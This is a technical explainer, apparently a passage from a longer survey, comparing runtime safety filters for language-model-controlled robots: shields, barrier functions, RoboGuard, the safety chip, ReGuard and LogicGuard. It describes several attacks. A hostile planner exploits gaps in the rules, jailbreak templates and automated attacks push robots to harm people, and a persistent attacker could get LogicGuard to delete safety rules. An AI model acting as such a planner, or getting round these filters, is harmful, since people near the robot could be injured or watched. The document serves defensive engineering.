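If an engineer knows the maximum sensor error, adding a margin restores the guarantee. In the earlier braking example, a robot moves towards a wall and can change its speed by at most 2 per step. Suppose its distance sensor can be wrong by up to two levels in either direction.

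The robot is moving at speed 4 and the sensor reports a distance of 10, but the true distance could be 8. Speed 5 would be safe if the sensor were exact. From distance 8, however, moving at speed 5 would leave a distance of 3, and the robot needs 4 at that speed, so the fastest safe speed is 4.

After that step, the true distance is at least 4, but the sensor could report 2. Subtracting the margin again gives 0, and a robot moving at speed 4 cannot stop within a distance of 0. A shield that relied on the latest reading alone would find no safe command, although the robot has enough room. The shield should therefore remember the smallest distance that is still possible and update it as follows:

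new bound = max(reading − 2, old bound − speed).

Here the new bound is max(0, 4) = 4, and the robot can safely slow to speed 3. The true distance is never below the bound, and the bound never falls by more than the robot's speed. The table of required distances therefore works for the bound as it did for the true distance. If the robot's movement is also uncertain, the engineer subtracts the largest distance the robot could have covered.

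The margin limits the robot's movement. The robot must stop when the bound reaches 0, and if a sensor always reads two levels too low, the shield underestimates the distance by four levels. The robot could then stop four levels short of the wall and never reach a charger mounted on the wall.

#### A set of labels

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) handles uncertain perception with a set of possible labels. This suits terrain labels, which are categories and so have no numeric value from which to subtract a margin. If an image could show a flat or a slippery floor, the network returns both labels, and the shield allows only commands that are safe for both. The robot therefore keeps to speed 3 whenever the floor might be slippery.

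Scarbro and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to decide how large the sets must be. They run the network on labeled images and enlarge the sets until they include the true label with a chosen probability. In a case study of a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, this reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state, compared with a shield that used a single answer.

Even if the chosen probability is 99.99%, the guarantee allows one miss in 10,000 images, which is again 18 an hour at 50 Hz. With the standard method, this also requires at least 9,999 calibration images, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every label.

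A bigger difficulty is that the calibration images must resemble those the robot meets later, which depend on where the planner sends it. Scarbro and colleagues explain that the guarantee they want requires calibration data from the situations that the most dangerous planner would lead the robot into. Images from ordinary operation may include few of these.

Sets of labels can also leave the robot without any permitted command. Suppose slippery ground requires a speed of at most 3, and soft ground requires at least 5 so that the robot doesn't sink. If the set contains both labels, no speed meets both requirements. An engineer can discover this before the robot runs by making the set itself the sensor reading and writing rules such as "if the set contains 'slippery', the speed is at most 3". The synthesis tool then checks every combination of labels.

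#### Certified positions from a camera

For some quantities, a program can compute a set certain to contain the true value. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this for a camera's position and orientation relative to an object of known shape, such as a road sign or the markings on a runway.

Before the robot runs, the program divides all possible positions and orientations into boxes. For each box, it computes every pixel the object could light up. When an image arrives, the program discards the boxes inconsistent with it, then uses the object's corners to shrink the rest. On 138 real images of a road sign, the resulting set always contained the true position and orientation, which a motion-capture system had measured.

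The method is still too slow to run in every control step. It took 3.39 seconds on average for a raw image and 2.14 seconds after simple noise removal. Even the shorter time spans more than 100 control steps at 50 Hz. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers over two metres in that time, and the shield would have to widen the set to account for this movement. Ladner and colleagues wrote the program in MATLAB and expect a faster language and a graphics card to speed it up.

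The sets are also larger than they first appear. After noise removal, they filled on average 1.17% of the space that the program searched. This space has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation, so a set of that volume, narrowed equally in all six, would still span about 48% of the range in each.

The certificate applies only if the object is clearly visible and the only one of interest in the image, and if noise affects at most 1% of the pixels, a limit Ladner and colleagues set from their experiments. These conditions are narrower than "the position is correct", so they are easier to test. The researchers mention bad weather and deliberate tampering with the object as open problems. The method also does not help with wet floors, because a puddle has no known shape.

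Rodríguez and Sánchez name this work as a next step for SafeTap. At present, their shield takes every reading at face value.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A margin works only if the error has a limit. If any label can be wrong, or a gust of wind can always knock the robot over, no shield can rule out a fall. The engineer can still ask for a limit on the probability of a fall, such as 5% per mission.

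*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves a limitation that applies whenever the permitted probability of a safety violation is strictly between 0 and 1. For any such limit, there are cases in which no shield can both keep every planner within the limit and leave alone every planner that is already within it.

The proof uses a small example, adapted here to a robot. The robot is equally likely to arrive at a ramp or a bridge. At each place it can take a careful route or a reckless one that always ends in a fall, and the probability of a fall must not exceed 50%. A planner that chooses the reckless route at only one of the two places, whichever it is, stays within the limit. If it chooses the reckless route at both, the robot always falls.

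Suppose the robot is at the ramp and the planner proposes the reckless route. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the planner would have done at the bridge, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the route, it interferes with a planner that was within the limit. If it allows reckless routes at both places, the robot falls every time under the worst planner.

If an attacker may control the language model, the engineer should choose the shield that keeps every planner within the limit. The shields in common use do not do this, because they compare each action with the safest one available at that moment and block it only if the extra risk is too large. Suppose a robot has to cross a patch of floor with a 10% risk of a fall, and can take two shortcuts on the way, each with its own 10% risk. Such a shield may accept both shortcuts, which raises the total risk to 27.1%.

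Heck and colleagues construct shields that do guarantee the limit. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each mission, it adds some of the choices the planner proposed, but only if even the worst planner it would then permit stays within the limit. The update has to wait until the mission is over. If the shield updated itself during a mission, it could allow the reckless route at the ramp in one mission and at the bridge in another, so it would not block a planner that is reckless everywhere.

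In one of the simulations, a greedy agent managed a device's power supply and risked running down the battery. Without a shield, it failed with a probability of 47.9%. A common type of shield allowed all of its actions, even when the limit on the failure probability was 1%. The online shield kept that probability at about 1% and still allowed 79% of the actions. Across the benchmarks, the online shield answered at least 700 queries per second, which would be fast enough for a 50 Hz robot.

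These shields also require the engineer to know the probability of every outcome. For a robot on wet tiles, somebody has to measure how often it slips at each speed.

Small risks also accumulate quickly at 50 Hz. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for a shield that allows an action only if a sufficiently careful continuation would keep the risk at or below λ. If perception is perfect, the robot starts safely and the shield always has an action to offer, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

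1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ at one in a million, this comes to 16.5% after one hour. Keeping it below 1% would require a λ of about one in 18 million.

### Harms that the rules cannot express

Even if all the premises hold, the shield enforces only the rules it was built from. It never receives the instruction, so it cannot check whether the translator's output matches what was asked. If somebody says "turn left" and the translator outputs a right turn, the shield allows the turn as long as it breaks none of those rules.

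This kind of mistake is a realistic concern. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that a robot may act differently when told to "grab" a red ball instead of to "pick it up". Language models cope much better with such rewording when they only have to produce text.

If the language model translates "Stop!" into a slow trot, SafeTap's rules allow the trot. The most important instructions should therefore not depend on the translation. A physical stop button avoids this problem because a sensor can detect the press, and the specification can include a rule for it: "if somebody has pressed the button, the speed falls to 0 as fast as the robot can brake". The shield can enforce this rule however the language model interprets the word "stop".

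The filter also does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task. A liveness rule can make the robot reach its charger, but many tasks, such as tidying a room, have no clear description in terms of the robot's variables.

#### The same bits in different situations

The shield computes its output from its state, the proposed command and the sensor word. If two situations produce the same words at every step, the shield must act the same way in both, even if only one is harmless.

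Suppose a robot walks across a kitchen at speed 2 and stops in front of a child. It may be carrying a toy or a sharp knife. SafeTap's sensor word has no field for what the robot is carrying or who is in front of it, so no rule can forbid the knife and allow the toy.

The engineer could add one bit for "carrying something sharp" and another for "a person is within reach". A rule could then keep the robot away from people while it holds a knife. But a camera has to supply both bits, so the labels could again be wrong. The rule would also stop the robot from handing a knife to a cook who asked for one. To allow that handover but block dangerous ones, the shield would need the person's age, and perhaps their intentions, as inputs.

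Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space and disastrous at the edge of a cliff. A shield handles the cliff case well because distance and speed are easy to measure. It is much less suited to harms that depend on what an object is for or what someone plans to do with it.

Some harms do not involve movement. A robot with a speaker can tell a patient to take the wrong dose of medicine, and one with a camera can record people in their homes. A shield on the walking commands cannot prevent either.

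### A hostile planner

The theorems guarantee that even a hostile planner cannot break the rules, but it can still choose the worst behaviour they allow. Under SafeTap's five system rules, it could make the robot gallop across flat, dry ground at speed 10 straight at a person, because none of those rules covers obstacles. It could also make the robot block a fire exit by standing still, or run down its battery far from the charger.

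A permissive shield gives such a planner more options. Rodríguez and colleagues recommend a permissive shield if the planner's policy should dominate and an intrusive one if the rules should, especially in critical tasks. A controller that only walks slowly would stop the robot from galloping at the person, but it would also make the robot nearly useless with a benign planner. The choice therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

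A hostile planner can also make a small failure of a premise more dangerous by keeping the robot at the edge of the winning region. In the braking example without a margin, suppose the sensor reports a distance of 9 when the true distance is 8. The shield then allows speed 5, and the robot hits the wall. A planner that approached at speed 2 would have left enough room to stop despite the same sensor error.

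The engineer can look for the worst behaviour the rules permit before using the robot. Heck and colleagues judge a shield by the most dangerous planner it allows, and the same idea works for rules without probabilities. The engineer treats the planner and the environment as a single opponent and uses a tool to compute the highest speed at which the robot could reach a person, and if that speed is unacceptable, a rule is missing.

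### How strong the guarantee is

Supporters of shields can answer that no safety method covers everything, and that a conditional guarantee on a few critical rules is still stronger than any test of the language model. The remaining risk then lies in the guarantee's assumptions, which engineers can check, rather than in a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Testing the model gives weaker assurance than the filter does. To be 95% confident that a model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester would need about 30,000 hours without a violation. The result would apply only to instructions like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones. The test would also have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

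A shield can greatly reduce violations even if a premise sometimes fails. Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe speed once in 100,000 commands, and the shield's terrain label is wrong once in 10,000 steps. A violation requires both errors at the same time. If the errors are independent, this happens at most once in a billion steps, or about once in 5,600 hours, compared with nearly twice an hour without the shield.

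The planner's unsafe requests and the shield's labelling errors will often not be independent. If both rely on the same terrain label, a wet floor labelled "flat" leads the planner to request more speed and the shield to allow it. A hostile planner could simply request top speed all the time, without using the label. In both cases, the violations could approach the full 18 an hour. The shield should therefore have its own sensor where possible, preferably of a different type from the planner's. For example, a sensor in the feet that detects slipping would not produce the same errors as a camera.

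Engineers can check only some of the premises. They can measure the shield's timing, restrict access to the motors and verify the finished machine before the robot takes a step. They can also test braking on the worst floor they expect. A program can detect that the slope has jumped by ten levels, but only once the robot has reached the kerb, which may be too late to prevent a fall. The accuracy of a camera's labels depends on another neural network, although it is smaller than the language model and has a narrower task. No program can confirm that the rules describe everything the engineer wanted to prevent.

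The supporters' answer is therefore strongest for limits on quantities that a robot can measure reliably, such as its speed, its battery level or its distance from a wall. A shield that enforces these limits can replace a large amount of testing, but the decisions that the language model makes within them, such as what to carry and whom to bring it to, still need to be tested.

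## How the shield compares with other filters for language-driven robots

Some filters can check decisions that a shield cannot, such as where a robot may carry a knife. Others enforce the same limits as a shield and are easier to build. The filters differ mainly in who writes the rules, whether they account for later control steps, and which guarantees still hold when the language model misbehaves.

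### Hand-written limits

The simplest filter is a short program of if-then checks, like the five-line one for SafeTap's example rules. An engineer writes every check, and the program runs almost instantly. In a comparison of shielding methods, Kim and colleagues point out that such checks can reject a command but can replace it only with a default, and that a safe default does not always exist. Standing still is a good default for a slow wheeled robot but not for one in mid-jump. The five-line filter avoids this problem by lowering a field's value to its limit, which works as long as each rule concerns a separate field.

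An engineer can also build look-ahead into the checks, such as the speed cap of 7 on dry ground in the slippery-floor example. This takes a minute for one rule, but when ten rules affect each other, it becomes hard to tell whether every situation still has a permitted command, which a realizability check can determine.

### A solver call in every control step

An engineer can also skip synthesis and give the rules directly to an SMT solver on the robot. In each control step, the solver looks for the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy every rule. The rules can use real numbers and recorded past values, and the method needs no computation in advance.

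However, the solver may find no valid command. In the braking example, the proposed speed of 6 breaks no rule yet, so the solver accepts it. Two steps later, no speed satisfies the rules because the robot cannot slow down enough, and it hits the wall.

A longer query helps. If the solver must find three consecutive speeds that keep the distance at 0 or more, it rejects 6 and returns 5. This works because the wall stays still. If the floor can turn slippery between steps, the query becomes "there is a command such that, for every next reading, there is a command ...". Each extra step adds another switch between "there is" and "for every", and the query soon takes too long to solve within a control loop. Synthesis solves this problem once, before the robot moves.

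This method suits software agents better than robots, because a software agent can usually wait and, if blocked, try something else. A robot about to hit a wall has no time for that. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that records an agent's tool calls, such as file operations and web access, and turns each enforcement decision into one SMT query. Because the record is finite, a temporal rule can be expanded into a formula without universal quantifiers. When a call breaks a rule, the solver returns the conflicting conditions, which identify the call.

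### The safety chip

The filter in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, checks the steps of a plan, such as "walk to bathroom", and leaves speeds and gaits to the robot's controller. A designer writes the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas, which is easier than writing them.

A program then turns the formulas into an automaton and checks each proposed action against it. If the constraint is "enter the bedroom before the living room" and the robot is still in the kitchen, the automaton blocks "walk to living room". GPT-4 explains the violation, and the planner proposes another action.

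Yang and colleagues tested 20 household tasks in simulated homes, with one to five constraints per task. One set of constraints concerned only the order of rooms, and the other also covered objects, as in "close the fridge if you have opened it". Each cell gives the percentage of runs that completed the task and the percentage that broke no constraint.

| Planner | Rooms only | Rooms and objects |
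|---|---|---|
| Not told the constraints | 90 / 38 | 94 / 30 |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100 / 56 | 100 / 56 |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76 / 84 | 88 / 94 |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 |

The last two rows differ only in the expert's check. An automaton enforces a mistranslated formula as strictly as a correct one, so translation errors caused both violations and failed tasks. The experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models probably translate better and follow constraints in a prompt more reliably.

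On a real four-legged Spot robot with up to ten constraints, the chip again prevented every violation, and 98% of the runs succeeded. The planner that only had the constraints in its prompt stayed safe in 34% of runs, and in none of those with more than five constraints. For this test, Yang and colleagues assumed that the formulas were correct and nothing mechanical failed.

The chip accepts an action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards. This check considers whether later actions can satisfy the rules, but not how the surroundings might change, because it assumes that every action has a known effect. That assumption is reasonable for rules about the order in which the robot visits rooms, but not for a floor that can become slippery. The chip also cannot compute a replacement for a blocked action, so the robot has to wait for the language model each time.

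### RoboGuard: rules written for the scene

The safety chip needs a person to check every formula, which is impossible if the relevant rules depend on what the robot finds in a building it has never seen. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, introduced, has a language model write the formulas while the robot works. It proceeds in four steps:

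1. Before the robot starts, an engineer supplies a few general rules in English and a list of the functions the robot can call. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.
2. The robot builds a map of places and objects and updates it as it moves.
3. A *root-of-trust* model, a language model that reads the rules and the map but never the user's words, reasons through each rule and writes LTL formulas about specific actions. If the map shows a person in one region, a formula might forbid going there.
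4. A program runs the proposed plan through an automaton built from these formulas. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out.

If the automaton rejects the plan, the published algorithm replaces the whole plan with the safety formulas. It would not, for example, remove one forbidden room from a tour of five and keep the other four. Ravichandran and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as following the user's wishes as far as possible.

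RoboGuard's output provably satisfies its formulas whatever plan the language model proposes. The theorems for shields give a similar guarantee, but an engineer has read a shield's rules and checked that the robot can keep them, whereas a model writes RoboGuard's formulas moments before they are applied.

#### Results under attack

Both the planner and the trusted model in the experiments were based on GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven harmful behaviours, such as colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching somebody. They wrote ten versions of the request for each behaviour and tried all 70 in three types of simulated environment, for 210 attempts per attack. In the automated attacks, another program repeatedly rewrote the request to make it more effective.

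| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack, prepared against the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack on the protected robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

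Huang and colleagues report in their survey that RoboGuard cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. The RoboGuard paper confirms this for the automated attack prepared in advance. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded about twice as often, in roughly 11 of 210 attempts. The robot completed all ten harmless test tasks with and without RoboGuard, but ten tasks are too few to detect a small loss of usefulness.

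On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With so few attempts, the true success rate with RoboGuard on could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. In one run, an attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard generated a formula that kept the robot away from them.

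Since both models were GPT-4o, the protection came from keeping the trusted model away from the attacker's words and making it reason only about safety. In the office environments, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of attempts when the trusted model reasoned step by step, and in 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly. Making its output more random raised the rate for direct writing to 25.7% but didn't change the rate for step-by-step reasoning.

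The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate formulas. In some tests, for example, the trusted model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

#### RoboGuard or a fixed-rule shield

RoboGuard can handle the earlier example of a robot that carries a knife towards a child. The map can contain both the knife and the child, and the trusted model can infer that the two should stay apart. Rodríguez and Sánchez's shield would need a new sensor field for every dangerous object the robot might meet.

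RoboGuard's proof covers only the rules that its trusted model writes. If the model omits a rule about a hammer, the robot can fetch the hammer for an attacker and the proof still holds. A shield can also omit a rule, but an engineer can review its rules once and test them for months, whereas RoboGuard's rules change with every map.

RoboGuard is also poorly suited to limiting speed or braking. Its formulas concern actions such as "go to region 2", and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable where a robot's dynamics are critical to safety. Each check takes one model query of about 4,300 tokens. That is less than the attacks needed (15 queries and 5 to 12 times as many tokens), but even one query takes too long for a 20-millisecond control step. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that RoboGuard filters plans before execution and cannot recover from or undo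 an action that goes wrong.

### Barrier functions

Filters from control theory work directly on movement. A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to every state of the robot, with h ≥ 0 for safe states. In each step, an optimizer looks for the movement closest to the proposed one that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state),

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Suppose a gripper is 20 centimetres from a bottle and must stay 5 centimetres away, so that h is 15. With γ = 0.2, h may fall to 12 in the next step, which lets the gripper come 3 centimetres closer. In the step after that it may come 2.4 centimetres closer, and it never crosses the limit.

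The engineer must choose an h that always leaves the robot an action satisfying the condition. In the braking example, the distance to the wall alone is a bad choice. With γ = 0.5, a robot at distance 10 and speed 4 may choose speed 5, which leaves a distance of 5. The condition then requires a distance of at least 2.5 after the next step, so the speed can be at most 2. But the robot can slow only to 3, so the optimizer finds no solution.

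A better choice for h is the distance minus the robot's stopping distance, as listed in the table for that example. With γ = 1, the filter then accepts exactly the speeds a shield accepts. Smaller values of γ make the robot brake earlier. Synthesis computes the safe situations from the rules, while the user of a barrier function has to find a suitable h for the robot. Barrier functions handle smooth movement in many dimensions well, and *Your Model Already Knows* describes them as fast and minimally invasive. They are less convenient for rules about order or memory, such as "no two jumps in a row".

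If h is suitable and the model of the robot's movement is accurate, the robot never leaves the safe states. Practical versions sometimes weaken this guarantee. The standard formulation in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a *slack variable*, which lets the optimizer break the condition in exchange for a penalty. The optimizer can then still find a solution when no movement satisfies the condition, but the guarantee doesn't hold whenever it breaks the condition. The paper's own filter works with vision-language-action policies that output movements in batches, and corrects each batch as a whole. On a real robot arm, it steered the gripper around a bottle and the arm still finished its task.

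For some harms, nobody can write down h. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns a filter from sensor data, such as camera images, for a robot that must lift an open bag without spilling the contents. A filter trained only on the labels "safe" and "failed" cannot measure how close the robot is to a spill until the last moment. In the paper's example, a filter that intervened as late as possible prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

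### A learned filter that recovers

Many filters for language models refuse when they detect danger. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can itself cause an accident, because a car heading for an obstacle still has to be steered. Their filter, ReGuard, has a monitor that predicts whether the agent's next action will make a later failure unavoidable, and a fallback policy that takes over if it will.

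Both parts come from a *safety value function*:

V(z) = max over all policies of (min over all future steps t of ℓ(sₜ)).

Here z is what the agent knows about the situation, sₜ is the true state at step t, and ℓ is the distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. V is the smallest distance that a car would ever reach under the safest possible policy. If V is negative, no policy can prevent a collision. The states with V ≥ 0 correspond to a shield's winning region.

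A filter with an exact V would intervene only when necessary. Pandya and colleagues approximate V by training a small language model in a simulator, so their filter has no formal guarantee. An engineer defines failure, and the model learns during training which actions lead to it.

When ReGuard steered a simulated car from a text description of the road, 77.3% of trips succeeded and 18.8% failed. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4% of trips. A filter trained with exact knowledge of the car's state failed in 13.2%, so much of ReGuard's failure rate may reflect the difficulty of the task. However, ReGuard's monitor failed to flag 44% of the actions from which its own fallback policy could not recover.

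The same trained ReGuard filter worked with three language models of different sizes. Like a shield, it needs no access to the planner's weights. Engineers must retrain it for each new definition of failure, and training requires a simulator that predicts real outcomes reliably. It is therefore most useful where engineers can simulate a hazard but cannot describe it in a few rules.

### Rules learned from past runs

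In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a second language model, the *critic*, reads the record of a run and then writes LTL rules. In the video game Minecraft, for example, it might write "always, if the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it does not craft another one in the next step". During the next run, a program checks each proposed action against these rules and prompts the planner for a new action if the proposed one breaks a rule.

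In simulation, LogicGuard raised the number of completed household tasks from 47 to 72 out of 100. LogicGuard's critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the agent needed 36 actions instead of 46 to mine a diamond.

These rules make a planner more competent, but they are a weak basis for safety. The critic learns from mistakes in earlier runs, so the robot may have to knock somebody over before a rule forbids it. LogicGuard also deletes a rule if the planner runs into it too often. This helps remove a mistaken rule about pickaxes, but a persistent attacker could use it to remove a safety limit. Gokhale and colleagues allow engineers to add fixed safety rules, although their experiments relied on the critic's rules. Engineers should exempt any fixed safety rules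 from deletion.

### Combining filters

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need several layers of protection that take context into account. Using several layers makes most sense for a robot that takes open-ended instructions and works near people. Such a robot could have a semantic check on its plan, a shield on its commands and a barrier function on its movements.

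| Layer | Example of a rule | When it runs | What it assumes about the other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic check | keep the knife out of the child's room | for each new plan or change in the map | the lower layers carry out the approved plan or report that they did not |
| Shield | at most speed 3 on slippery ground | every control step | nothing about the plan, but the movement layer must execute its commands within a known tolerance |
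| Barrier function | keep the arm 5 centimetres from any object | every movement | the commands leave it enough time and space to react |

The assumptions in the last column need as much care as the rules. For example, the barrier function may change the movement the shield commanded. If it only slows the robot, the robot still obeys the rule "at most speed 3" but may break a rule such as "at least speed 5 on a road crossing". The engineer should therefore treat the slowdown as part of the environment when computing the shield.

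A similar problem arises when the shield overrides an action in an approved plan. Suppose the plan leads past the child's room, and the shield replaces a right turn with a left turn to avoid an obstacle. The robot may then enter the room with the knife, because the shield has no information about rooms.

One solution is to let the semantic check set an input that the shield reads, such as a bit that marks the area on the left as forbidden. One precomputed shield can cover every value of this input, just as it can cover a changing speed limit. The trusted model can then adapt the robot's behaviour to the scene, but no value it sets can make the shield break another rule.

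A filter's location also affects which attacks it can stop. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who alter the traffic between a robot and a language model on a remote server, so that a harmless command reaches the robot as a harmful one. A check on the server would miss the change, but a shield on the robot would receive the altered command and block it if it risked breaking a rule.

A second layer helps only against the hazards it covers. For example, adding a shield for speed and gait to RoboGuard would not help stop an attack that makes the robot secretly watch someone.

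Extra layers also add delays and cause more unnecessary overrides. A warehouse robot that accepts only instructions from a fixed menu probably doesn't need a semantic check. If its limits are simple thresholds that do not interact, hand-written checks can replace the shield.

The next table summarizes the choice of filter. The studies used different robots, tasks, attacks and definitions of failure, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

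| Filter | Who writes the rules | Does it look ahead? | What the proof covers | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written limits | an engineer | only as far as the engineer has worked out | nothing, unless somebody verifies the program | no separate test in these studies |
| Solver in every step | an engineer | no, or a few steps at a rising cost | any command it finds satisfies the current rules, but it may find none | less than 0.2 ms per call for small sets of rules |
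| Synthesized shield | an engineer | yes, for everything the assumptions allow | the rules hold for every planner if the premises hold | no violations in SafeTap's simulations |
| Safety chip | a designer in English, with a model's translation and an expert's check | through the rules, but not the surroundings | the automaton blocks every violation of the formulas if its information is correct | 100% of runs safe with checked formulas, 84–94% without |
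| RoboGuard | a designer for general rules, a trusted model for specific ones | over the proposed plan | the output satisfies the formulas that the model wrote | attack success down from 92.3% to 2.3%, or 5.2% for the best-informed attacker |
| Barrier function | an engineer, who chooses h | yes, if h accounts for braking | the robot stays in safe states if h and the motion model are right | a real arm avoided a bottle and finished its task |
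| ReGuard | an engineer defines failure, and training does the rest | yes, by a learned estimate | nothing for the trained filter | 18.8% of simulated drives failed |
| LogicGuard | a model, from past runs | only through rules learned from earlier mistakes | nothing about whether the rules are right | household tasks completed up from 47% to 72% |
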